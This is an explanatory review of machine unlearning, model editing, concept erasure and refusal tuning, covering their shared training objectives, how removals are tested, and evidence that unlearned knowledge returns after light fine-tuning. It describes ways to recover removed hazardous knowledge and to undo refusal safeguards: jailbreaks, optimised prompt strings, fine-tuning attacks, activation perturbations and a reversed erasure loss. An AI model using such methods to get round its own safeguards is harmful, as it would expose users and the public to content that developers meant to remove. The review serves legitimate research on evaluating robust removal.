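# Do unlearning, model editing, concept erasure and refusal tuning fail in the same way?

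## What are the four techniques, and how are they tested?

Machine unlearning, model editing, concept erasure and refusal tuning all change how an AI model behaves after its developers have finished training it. They have separate research literatures and address different worries: private data, outdated facts, copied artistic styles and help with weapons. But all four are usually meant to change the model's behavior on one set of inputs and leave it the same on all others. They also draw the same complaint, that what was removed tends to come back.

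A language model or image generator calculates its output using weights, which the NTIA, a US government agency, defines as "numerical parameters" that help determine the model's output for a given input. The weights are the same for every user and every question. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output, so they differ from input to input. Researchers also call them internal representations, because they encode information about the input. Developers first produce the weights by pretraining, in which they run the model over a huge collection of text or images and gradually adjust the weights until its predictions are good. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a comparatively small amount of data.

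The cleanest way to remove something from a model would be to remove it from the training data and repeat the pretraining, but this is seldom practical. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) reports that training a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion without explicit pictures took 150,000 hours of processor time, and that version still drew some nudity. Methods that use less computation have to work on the finished model. According to *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta et al., 2026), this is difficult in both text and image models because many tasks share the representations that hold knowledge, so removing one association can disturb unrelated behaviour.

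### The techniques and their purposes

Machine unlearning began with privacy. European law lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, but deleting a database record does not change a model that has already trained on it. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, still consider this the most workable use, since the data to remove is specific and identifiable. Safety researchers adopted unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge, which is a vaguer target. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is the standard example. It uses several thousand multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a stand-in for what a malicious user would want to know. In biology, Li, Pan and colleagues wanted a model to keep textbook facts (mitochondria power the cell) and lose expert virology, such as methods for reconstructing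 viruses. The questions do not include recipes for actual weapons, and the hope is that a model without the precursor knowledge could not work them out. The attraction of unlearning over other safeguards is that a model cannot leak knowledge it lacks, whatever trick a user tries.

Model editing replaces a fact, whereas unlearning removes it. Developers might use it to update outdated information in a model, and researchers have used it to study where a model stores facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changed the weights of the language model GPT-2 XL so that it gave Pierre Curie's field as medicine instead of physics. They chose false statements because the model initially gives them a low probability, which makes the edit a harder test. A good edit should work however the prompt is worded, so the model should place Curie in medicine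 whenever his field comes up. It should also leave the model's output about other people unchanged, even where that output is wrong. For example, GPT-2 XL misidentified another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, and a good edit to Curie's field would not change that.

The phrase "concept erasure" covers two different operations. In image generation, it means stopping a model from drawing a particular style or subject. Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion so that a prompt naming Van Gogh no longer produced his style, and they did the same for living artists whose work the model could imitate. They changed the weights because the model was public, and anyone with the code could switch off the filter for explicit images that came with its first release. How far the erasure should reach depends on the target. Erasing Van Gogh's style should affect prompts that ask for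 it and leave other painters' styles intact, whereas erasing nudity should remove it even from images whose prompts never mentioned it.

The other meaning of concept erasure is removing a concept from a model's internal representations, whether or not the model generates pictures or text. *LEACE* (2023) applies its method to BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. The method removes information about a person's gender from the numbers BERT computes for a short biography. It changes the numbers as little as possible, so that another program can still use them to predict the person's profession. The guarantee of erasure is exact, but it covers only linear classifiers, which weight the numbers and add them up. A more flexible classifier may still recover the concept, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out.

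Of the four techniques, refusal tuning is the most familiar to chatbot users. Developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and on ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The chatbot should then refuse to explain how to build a bomb but still explain how fireworks get their colours. Li and colleagues described this in 2024 as the primary safeguard against misuse. Refusal tuning is not designed to remove knowledge, so a chatbot that declines to describe a bomb may still be able to do so.

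### Two demands

In the unlearning literature, the forget set contains the examples on which the model's behaviour should change, and the retain set contains those on which it should stay the same. The forget set was originally part of the training data, but the term can reasonably also cover facts to edit, a concept to erase or requests to refuse.

| Technique | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
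| Machine unlearning | Expert virology | General biology and everyday text |
| Model editing | Statements of Pierre Curie's field, in any wording | Statements about Millikan and everyone else |
| Concept erasure, images | Prompts for Van Gogh's style | Prompts for other styles and subjects |
| Concept erasure, representations | The gender information in a biography | Everything else in the same biography |
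| Refusal tuning | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |

Erasure from representations fits least well, because the same biographies serve as both forget and retain examples and only the property of interest differs. For the other techniques, the retain set leaves out much of what the model should keep, because nobody can write all of it down. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models to unlearn hazardous biology, using 1,600 passages as the forget set and at most 1,600 passages of Wikipedia text to represent everything the model should keep. Gandikota and colleagues used no retain examples. They trained on the name of the concept and checked afterwards whether the model could still produce other styles.

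Developers often combine the two demands into a single training loss with a term for each, called a two-term objective. Researchers disagree about whether that makes the four techniques one problem. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "unlearning" for producing a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. By that standard, refusal, editing and output suppression are different tasks, and each needs its own criteria. They also observe that the scope of many removal requests depends on someone's policy. "Forget Stephen King" might cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the films, and no dataset determines which. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, draw a different distinction, between undoing the effect of particular training examples and removing the whole concept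 that those examples illustrate.

These are good reasons not to judge all four techniques by one standard of success, but weaker reasons to expect them to fail differently, because methods with different aims can still train a model in much the same way. Some methods also fit more than one category. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), for example, presents an unlearning method that trains the model to refuse on the forget set and to match its old behaviour on the retain set.

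### What the tests can show

The obvious way to check a removal is to test whether the changed model fails questions on the topic it should have forgotten but still passes a general test. This measures the model's outputs under only one way of asking. Yoon and colleagues note that a model that refused every question on the topic would do very well on this check, whatever its weights still contained. Researchers therefore also attack the changed model to see whether they can recover what was supposed to be removed.

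A prompt attack changes only the input. Mild versions reword the question, translate it or add background before it, such as a book summary. Stronger ones use jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) or have a computer search for a string of characters that produces the answer. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), an early collection of such tests, examined a model whose developers had tried to make it forget Harry Potter. If rewording brings the answer back, the removal did not extend far beyond the phrasings in the training examples. If the answer stays hidden, the test shows little. Che and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible, and that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe.

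A tampering attack changes the model's weights or activations. People who use a chatbot through its website cannot do this, but anyone who downloads a model with public weights can, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. Fine-tuning is the most common tampering attack, and what researchers can conclude from it depends almost entirely on the fine-tuning data.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual fine-tuning attack, in which the attacker has a small portion of the forget set (the material to be removed) or a related set. Fine-tuning on the removed material itself measures how hard the removal is to undo, which is what matters to somebody worried about misuse. It cannot show whether the model still had the knowledge if the attacker has just supplied the answers. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) therefore tests with related data that gives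 no direct information about the test questions. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a stricter test. They gather facts that nobody could guess from one another, split them at random, fine-tune the unlearned model on one part and test it on the other. Learning the dates of other events does not reveal whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, so if fine-tuning on those dates restores this one, the weights must have held it.

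Fine-tuning on unrelated text, such as general Wikipedia articles, gives strong evidence when it works, provided the text really is unrelated. A failure is weaker evidence, because the fine-tuning may have changed the model too little.

Researchers can also leave the weights unchanged and train a probe, a small classifier, to read the removed information from the activations. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses evidence from representations to argue that a model can score low on the forget set while much of the information remains recoverable inside it. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it when answering, a limitation that Meng and colleagues also mention. A failed probe is even harder to interpret, because a fact can be stored in the weights without appearing in the activations for a given prompt. Deeb and Roger give the example of a popular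 unlearning method that leaves probes with poor accuracy but is still vulnerable to jailbreaks.

Altering activations comes closer to a causal test. The tester adds a calculated disturbance to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the lost behaviour returns. If it does, the mechanism behind the behaviour has survived, though perhaps no ordinary prompt could trigger it. Che and colleagues defend such severe tests by analogy with engineering, where a building has to bear several times its expected load. They also propose using tampering to estimate the danger from prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet.

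### Why recovery needs a control model

An attack that adds information may teach the model what the removal took out. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with Phi-1.5, a small language model that predates TOFU, a popular set of questions about invented authors. The model therefore had no knowledge of these authors to recover. Yet after fine-tuning on some of the questions, it did significantly better on the rest, which concerned different people, because it had learned accidental regularities that the questions share.

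Prompts can carry information too. Feng and colleagues roughly estimate that an optimised string of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits. About 1,430 bits would be enough to encode the answers behind the 55% accuracy that an earlier attack reached on the WMDP biology questions. The estimate is only an upper limit, and the earlier attack used fewer than ten questions to find its string, but an experiment supports the idea. Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a model on the test questions and searched for a string that worked on that copy. When they put the same string before the questions given to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

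Testers therefore need a control, a comparable model trained without the forget material. They attack both models in the same way and count as recovery only what the changed model gains beyond the control. The control also helps them avoid treating every correct answer as a failure to forget. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that a model retrained without the forget set may still answer some questions about it correctly by generalising from the remaining data, so a score of zero is not always the right target. For a large model, a true control requires the retraining that researchers were trying to avoid, so they often test with invented facts or facts too arbitrary to guess instead.

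Deeb and Roger also report a recovery rate, which is the changed model's accuracy on the removed material after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy after the same attack. This corrects for a general gain in test-taking skill, which would lift both models, but not for lucky guesses. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25% accuracy, so if the original model scores 70%, a model that had lost all the removed material would still show a recovery rate of about 36%. Accuracy also depends on the form of the answer. In one of Feng and colleagues' comparisons, the same prompt attack produced 53.9% accuracy when the model only had to pick a letter and 26.3% when it had to write the answer out.

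### Three suspected weaknesses

Tests of this kind suggest that removals may fail in three ways. The change may be shallow, altering what the model outputs while leaving the underlying knowledge or ability in its weights. Relearning may be quick, so that a little fine-tuning restores what took far more effort to suppress. And the model may draw the boundary between forbidden or edited inputs and ordinary ones in the wrong place. A boundary that is too narrow lets the same request through in other words, while one that is too wide causes collateral damage, the loss of knowledge or ability that the developers meant to keep. General examinations detect this damage poorly, which is why *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adds harmless questions much closer to the removed knowledge.

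All three weaknesses may follow from the objective that the techniques share, or they may have other causes. When the loss is computed on a list of forget examples and a list of retain examples, any change to the weights that gets those examples right will achieve a low loss, however superficial the change is. The loss places no direct constraint on inputs that appear in neither list. But perhaps brief fine-tuning makes shallow changes whatever its objective, or perhaps a model's knowledge is too entangled for any method to remove one piece cleanly.

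## Do the four techniques minimise the same objective?

One formula covers most of the methods, and one editing method and one erasure method are the same calculation with different inputs. Other methods fit the formula only loosely. The formula is also so general that fitting it is weaker evidence that the methods are related than it seems.

The formula is the two-term objective:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

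$\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss, averaged over the forget set, falls as behaviour on that set changes in the intended way. The retain loss falls as behaviour on the retain set gets closer to the original. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the total, and $\alpha$ sets how much forgetting the developers will give up to preserve other behaviour. No single setting suits every method. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), the balancing weights range from 0.01 to 11 across eight unlearning losses.

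### Unlearning

A language model assigns a probability $p_\theta(y|x)$ to each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Ordinary training makes correct answers likelier by minimising the cross-entropy, $-\log p_\theta(y|x)$. Gradient difference keeps this loss for the retain set and reverses its sign for the forget set:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\log p_\theta(y|x)] - \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\log p_\theta(y|x)]$$

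where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over a set. The trouble is that the forget half has no lower limit. As a probability approaches zero its logarithm heads for minus infinity, so training can always reduce the loss by making a forgotten answer less likely still. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, trained a model on the forget half alone, a method known as gradient ascent. Its general performance soon fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. They blame the size of the training steps, which does not shrink once the model has stopped predicting the answer.

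Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the new probability with the original model's, $p_0(y|x)$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Each training step is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start, $r$ and the multiplier are both 1, so NPO begins as gradient ascent. With $\beta$ set to 1, the multiplier falls to about 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and it continues towards zero as the answer becomes less likely. If $\beta$ approaches zero, the multiplier approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues use the usual cross-entropy on the retain set as the retain term.

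Both terms vary between methods. Some methods measure retention by the KL divergence, a measure of how much the new model's predicted probabilities differ from the original's. Some train the model to give a substitute answer, such as "I don't know", to questions about what it should forget. Some objectives also have more than two terms, and one method that Zhang and colleagues describe adds up four.

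RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, ignores the model's answers and works on its activations. Li and colleagues introduced it together with the WMDP questions. If $h_\theta(x)$ is the vector of activations at a chosen layer, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\|^2$$

where $u$ is a random direction that the developers fix in advance, $c$ is a length and $h_0(x)$ is the original model's activations. On virology text the later layers receive a meaningless vector, and on ordinary text they receive roughly what they always did. RMU needs only plain documents. The methods that train a substitute answer need questions and answers, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) leaves several of them out of its WMDP tests for that reason. The form of the available data can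 therefore settle which loss developers use.

### Editing and erasure by least squares

Model editors often solve for new weights directly instead of training towards them. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced the best-known method for many edits at once, MEMIT. It treats certain weight matrices in a language model as lookup tables. A vector $k$ that encodes "Pierre Curie" goes in, and the product $Wk$, which carries stored facts about him, comes out. The editor first searches for an output vector $v$ that would make the model name medicine as Curie's field. The search puts random text in front of the prompt, so that the result does not depend on one context. The editor then changes $W$ so that $k$ produces $v$:

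$$\min_W \; \sum_{i \in \text{forget}} \|W k_i - v_i\|^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_{j \in \text{retain}} \|W k_j - W_0 k_j\|^2$$

The left-hand sum is the forget term. The right-hand sum is the retain term, which measures how far the new matrix's outputs stray from those of the original matrix, $W_0$, and $\lambda$ plays the part of $\alpha$. Since everything here is a squared error, the best $W$ has an exact formula:

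$$W = W_0 + R K^{\top} \left(\lambda C_0 + K K^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K$ are the forget inputs, and $R$ is the difference between their target outputs and the outputs $W_0$ gives. $C_0$ is the sum of $k_j k_j^{\top}$ over the retain inputs. It is larger along the directions those inputs use, so the inverse keeps the change small along them. Nobody can list everything a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate the average of $k_j k_j^{\top}$ from a sample of inputs and multiply it by a weight, typically 15,000, which makes $C_0$ equivalent to a sum over 15,000 typical inputs.

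*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces UCE, which erases concepts from text-to-image models by minimising the same least-squares sum as MEMIT. These models turn the prompt into vectors, and UCE edits the cross-attention matrices that pass those vectors to the part of the model that generates the image. For an artist such as Van Gogh, the forget input is the vector for the artist's name, and the desired output is whatever the original matrix gives for a more general word such as "art". For nudity, the desired output is what the original matrix gives for an empty prompt. The retain inputs are the vectors of concepts to keep, and $\lambda$ is 1.

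In an appendix, Gandikota and colleagues derive MEMIT's update from UCE's. Given the same matrix, vectors and weight, the two methods would compute the same new matrix. UCE's derivation needs one fewer assumption. MEMIT's original derivation assumes that pretraining left $W_0$ as the best possible fit to the facts stored in it, whereas UCE defines the right output for a retained concept as the one the model already gives.

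The editing methods differ in their inputs. MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers and samples its retain inputs, while UCE lets the user name the concepts to protect. The UCE forget set is also tiny. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, observe that methods of this type define the target by a few short prompts that name it. Not all of them have a real retain set. The general formula for the family in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) contains only the forget sum. When Gandikota and colleagues erased objects such as French horns, they listed no concepts to preserve. Without such a list, UCE reduces to an earlier method, TIME, which penalises all changes to the matrix equally.

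Two other editing methods each turn one of the sums into a hard constraint. ROME, the method behind the Pierre Curie edit, handles one fact at a time. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) shows that ROME minimises the retain sum on condition that the edited input gives exactly the new output, $Wk = v$. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) constrains retention instead. It drops the retain sum and multiplies the change to the matrix by a projection, which removes any part of the change that would affect the retained inputs. Within that limit, it fits the new facts as well as possible.

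Taken literally, AlphaEdit's constraint would usually forbid any edit. The input vectors in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 dimensions. According to Gupta and colleagues, editors in practice preserve so many inputs that these span the whole space, and ROME's formula works only if they do. This leaves no direction free for AlphaEdit to use. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if the retained inputs have almost no component along it (an eigenvalue of 0.01 or less). Because of this tolerance, AlphaEdit does not guarantee that retained outputs stay identical.

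Some evidence suggests that the choice between penalty and constraint matters little. Gupta and colleagues compared ROME and MEMIT on single facts, editing one layer with each. They combined success on the edit, on rewordings and on neighbouring facts into a score out of 100. Both methods scored 92.34 on the language model GPT-J, and their scores were less than one point apart on two other models. The comparison covers only a constraint on the edit, and only one fact at a time. AlphaEdit's constraint on retention is a larger departure, and it is no longer unique to editing, since *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses a null-space projection for unlearning.

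### Erasure without a retain set

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that removed Van Gogh's style in the first experiments on erasure, has no retain term. An image generator of this kind starts from random noise and removes a little at each step. At every step it predicts the noise in the current image $x_t$, and its prediction $\epsilon(x_t, c)$ depends on the prompt $c$. The difference between the prediction for "Van Gogh" and the prediction for an empty prompt, $\varnothing$, points towards his style. ESD fine-tunes the model to go the other way:

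$$L = \mathbb{E}\left\| \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \left[\epsilon_0(x_t, \varnothing) - \eta\left(\epsilon_0(x_t, c) - \epsilon_0(x_t, \varnothing)\right)\right] \right\|^2$$

The number $\eta$ sets how strongly to steer away from the concept. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) call this steering negative guidance and show that switching it to positive guidance gives a loss for restoring the concept.

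The formula has no term for preserving other painters' styles, so ESD protects them by limiting which weights it trains. To erase a style, it trains only the cross-attention weights, which respond to the words of the prompt, so this should have little effect on prompts that don't name the artist. To erase nudity, which can appear unprompted, it trains the other weights instead. Preserving other styles and subjects also depends on stopping early enough, since the model can already draw them when training starts.

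LEACE, which removes a concept from a language model's internal numbers, differs in another way. Let $h$ be the numbers the model computes for a biography and $z$ the person's gender. LEACE looks for a correction $r$ that solves

$$\min_r \; \mathbb{E}\|r(h) - h\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Cov}(r(h), z) = 0$$

where $r$ may only multiply $h$ by a matrix and add a constant. Zero covariance means that the corrected numbers have the same average for men and for women. The average score of a linear classifier, as a weighted sum of those numbers, is then the same for both groups too. It follows that no such classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the biography. The solution needs no gradual training. LEACE rescales the numbers until they are uncorrelated and equally variable, deletes the direction that still correlates with gender, and reverses the rescaling.

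Like ROME, LEACE treats the intended change as a constraint and minimises the disturbance. ROME's constraint specifies an output, whereas LEACE's applies to the information itself, though only to what a linear classifier could extract. No other method here constrains information in this way.

### Refusal tuning

The simplest form of refusal tuning is supervised training, which minimises the cross-entropy on the developers' refusals, $y_{\text{refuse}}$, and on their helpful answers, $y_{\text{help}}$:

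$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}}|x)] - \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[\log p_\theta(y_{\text{help}}|x)]$$

If the developers simply mix the two kinds of example, the proportions of the mixture take the place of $\alpha$. The forget half is the same loss that some unlearning methods use to train a model to reply "I don't know", with only the prompts and the wording of the reply changed.

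Preference training fits less neatly. Developers collect pairs of answers and mark one as better. For a bomb request the better answer, $y_w$, is the refusal and the worse one, $y_l$, is the instructions; for a question about fireworks, the helpful answer wins. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns such judgements into a reward, then trains the model to earn a high reward while a KL penalty discourages it from drifting away from the original. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets a similar effect from the pairs alone:

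$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta} \, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w|x)}{p_0(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l|x)}{p_0(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the ratios measure how far each answer's probability has moved from its original value. Zhang and colleagues obtained NPO by deleting the preferred answer's term from this formula, so an unlearning loss is part of a refusal-tuning loss.

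The drift penalty in preference training doesn't fit neatly into the two-term objective, where only the retain set ties the model to its old behaviour. Preference training applies the penalty to every training prompt, including harmful ones, so it partly counteracts the change the developers want. By contrast, one of the unlearning methods that Zhang and colleagues list rewards distance from the original model on the forget set.

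Circuit breakers, a newer defence against harmful answers, go back to activations. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) uses a loss of this shape:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\max\left(0, \cos(h_\theta(x), h_0(x))\right)\right] + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\|$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the forget term turns the activations on harmful text away from their original direction. The retain term is nearly the same as RMU's, but it also covers examples of refusals so that the model keeps refusing in words where it already does. Leaving those examples out made the model more robust but damaged its general abilities. Similar formulas are not always interchangeable, however, as training failed to converge when the researchers replaced the cosine with RMU's random-vector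 loss.

### Penalty, constraint or neither

| Method | What replaces the old output | What protects everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Nothing in particular; the old answer becomes unlikely | Penalty |
| NPO with a retain term | Nothing in particular, with a brake on the change | Penalty |
| RMU | Activations along a random direction | Penalty |
| MEMIT | A new fact | Penalty |
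| ROME | A new fact, by constraint | Penalty |
| AlphaEdit | A new fact | Constraint, with a tolerance |
| UCE | The output for another concept, such as "art" | Penalty |
| ESD | A noise prediction steered away from the concept | Implied by which weights it trains |
| LEACE | The same numbers without the linear trace, by constraint | Penalty |
| Supervised refusal | A refusal | Penalty |
| Preference training | The preferred answer, here a refusal | Penalty on drift, for all prompts |
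| Circuit breakers | Activations at right angles to the old ones | Penalty |

The methods' objectives are far more similar in how they protect the model's other outputs than in what they specify should replace the old one. Model editing requires a specified replacement. Gradient difference and NPO only lower the probability of one answer, without specifying which outputs should become more likely instead. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss a finding that models unlearned in this way stop producing the target sentence but still produce paraphrases of it.

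### Similar losses, different goals

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Editing as Unlearning* that replacing a fact differs little from removing it. If "I don't know" counts as the empty answer, unlearning a fact means editing it to that answer, so they test editing methods as unlearning methods. The argument works for the model's behaviour but less well for what the model still stores, since a model can learn to reply "I don't know" without losing the fact.

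Refusal tuning is not meant to remove knowledge, so it has not failed at its own task just because a chatbot that refuses to share bomb-making knowledge still contains it. The same finding would count heavily against a method presented as removing the knowledge. If a user can easily switch off the refusal, the tuning has failed whether the goal was to refuse or to remove the knowledge.

Even within unlearning, researchers disagree about the goal. Triantafillou and colleagues formally distinguish untraining from unlearning, given a model trained on data $D$ and a forget set $S$ drawn from $D$. Untraining should produce a model indistinguishable from one trained on $D$ without $S$, whereas unlearning should produce one indistinguishable from a model trained on $D$ without $S^{\text{full}}$, which is every example in $D$ of the concept or behaviour that $S$ illustrates.

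Suppose $S$ is three articles about the Eiffel Tower out of thousands. A model retrained without those three would still know where the tower is, so untraining them requires almost no change, while unlearning the tower requires a large one. The distinction also affects testing. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a particular text was in the training data. If it fails on the three articles, that is some evidence of successful untraining, but it doesn't show whether the model has lost the subject. Whether the surviving paraphrases count as a defect in NPO also depends on NPO's goal, which Triantafillou and colleagues regard as an open question.

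Their definition of unlearning is hard to apply in practice, as they acknowledge, because developers usually cannot list every example of a concept. For a general ability, such as detecting edges in images, there may be no natural set of examples to leave out. The forget texts for dangerous knowledge may not have been in the training data.

Yoon and colleagues reserve the word "unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. So they would not call the removal of hazardous knowledge, as in WMDP, unlearning, though it is a standard example of unlearning under Triantafillou and colleagues' definition.

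The argument for the strict usage is that a model can keep an ability even after it stops answering the examples that taught it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to make the model unlearn it. The model would pass a simple test if it refused the original problems. But if it still solves new problems better because of that data, the data's influence remains, and a comparison with a model retrained without the data would reveal this.

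Yoon and colleagues also answer the objection that a definition based on retraining is useless because retraining a large model is impractical. They reply that researchers can name the closest available substitute, and that difficulty doesn't change the goal. Another objection is that a retrained model may be a poor target because it might invent answers or still know the deleted facts from other sources. They accept both points, but say that anyone who wants guaranteed silence is asking for a policy on outputs, which is something different. They consider it a reasonable compromise to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning", provided each qualifier comes with a definite guarantee and a model to compare against.

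This distinction affects what a paper may claim, but it does not divide the loss functions into groups. Yoon and colleagues classify methods by their main aim, and their groups cut across the four techniques: they put RMU and circuit breakers under "obfuscation", and "I don't know" training under "refusal". But none of the loss functions above refers to a retrained model, so a developer could use gradient difference for both a privacy request and a safety policy. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) note in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that researchers often apply similar methods to both problems.

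### How far the objective is shared

MEMIT and UCE minimise the same objective. The objectives are nearly the same where researchers in one field have adopted a loss from another, as with DPO and NPO or the two uses of a trained "I don't know". ESD and LEACE share an objective only in the sense that both try to change one thing and leave the rest intact.

That sense is broad enough to include methods that remove nothing. Liu and Zhang describe DreamBooth, which teaches an image generator a new subject, such as somebody's dog, from a few photographs. Its loss adds a term for the new photographs to a weighted term that preserves the model's ability to generate dogs in general. This is the same two-term objective, except that the first term teaches the model something instead of removing it. If removal methods share weaknesses that addition methods lack, the two-term form alone cannot explain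 them.

The four techniques more plausibly share a narrower feature. Their removal losses score a model's outputs or activations on listed examples, and only LEACE has a term for whether the information is still recoverable. Liu and Zhang formalise this for image erasure, where the usual condition sets the probability of a forbidden image to zero for each prompt on a target list, and only for the current weights.

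MEMIT changes facts in a language model and UCE changes the pictures an image model generates, but they compute their updates with the same formula. If the objective determines how a removal fails, the two should fail in much the same way, so comparing their failures is a way to check how much the objective explains.

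## What comes back after a language model is made to unlearn?

When common unlearning methods target knowledge that a language model learned in pretraining, most of it comes back, usually after a little fine-tuning and often when the fine-tuning text does not contain it. Facts that the model learned through fine-tuning just before unlearning sometimes seem to disappear. Deeb and Roger found both results in 2024, and later experiments have mostly been about how the knowledge survives and which texts are enough to restore it.

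### Recovering facts the attacker never supplied

Deeb and Roger ran their split-facts test on Meta's Llama 3 8B. They divided each collection of facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, into five parts of 157 facts. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on four parts (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth.

The unlearning covered both the 628 facts and the other 157. If it only gave the model a general tendency to answer such questions wrong, fine-tuning on the 628 could reverse that tendency for the 157 as well. If it deleted the facts, accuracy on the 157 would stay near guessing after the fine-tuning.

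The idea also has a formal version. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The removal is complete if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the unlearned weights would look no different if the World Health Organization dated from 1949 instead of 1948. The attack can show that $I$ is above zero, but it cannot show that $I$ is zero. A model that suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, for example, might pass the test with all its knowledge intact. The test also needs independent facts, so it doesn't work for a skill such as programming.

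Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, RMU and fine-tuning on random wrong answers, at strengths that reduced the model's accuracy on other questions by at most 5%. The pretrained facts came from the event years, the MMLU exam questions, and a version of the WMDP questions without near-duplicates. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, far above what guessing could produce, and it was often high even when they left out the retain term.

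For a fourth collection, they invented people with random birth years and taught these to the model by fine-tuning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years reached 31.2% accuracy after the same attack. So if the original model knew nearly all the birth years, complete removal would give a recovery rate of roughly 35%.

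Another of their experiments suggests that the attack can find birthdays that are still in the model. They taught the birthdays by training only the first half of the model's layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half, which left the knowledge in place. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and the attack quickly brought it back to 83%.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove. This explanation is tentative because they tested only one dataset of facts added by fine-tuning. Still, it is a reason for caution about TOFU and other tests that use invented facts, since a method could do well on them without removing pretrained knowledge.

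### How a fact survives

Training can stop a model from giving an answer by weakening whatever produces the answer, or by leaving that intact and adding something that counteracts it. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that common unlearning methods mostly do the second.

Researchers made two small models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, unlearn facts about celebrities that both knew from pretraining. They then fine-tuned each model on 10% or 30% of the forget set (the facts to be unlearned) and tested it on the rest. As a milder attack, they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. The Llama model originally answered 92% of the questions correctly.

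| Unlearning method (Llama 3.2) | Accuracy after 10% of the forget set | After 30% | After everyday instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 73% | 17% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 55% | 33% |
| DPO | 32% | 47% | 15% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| RMU | 53% | 76% | 14% |

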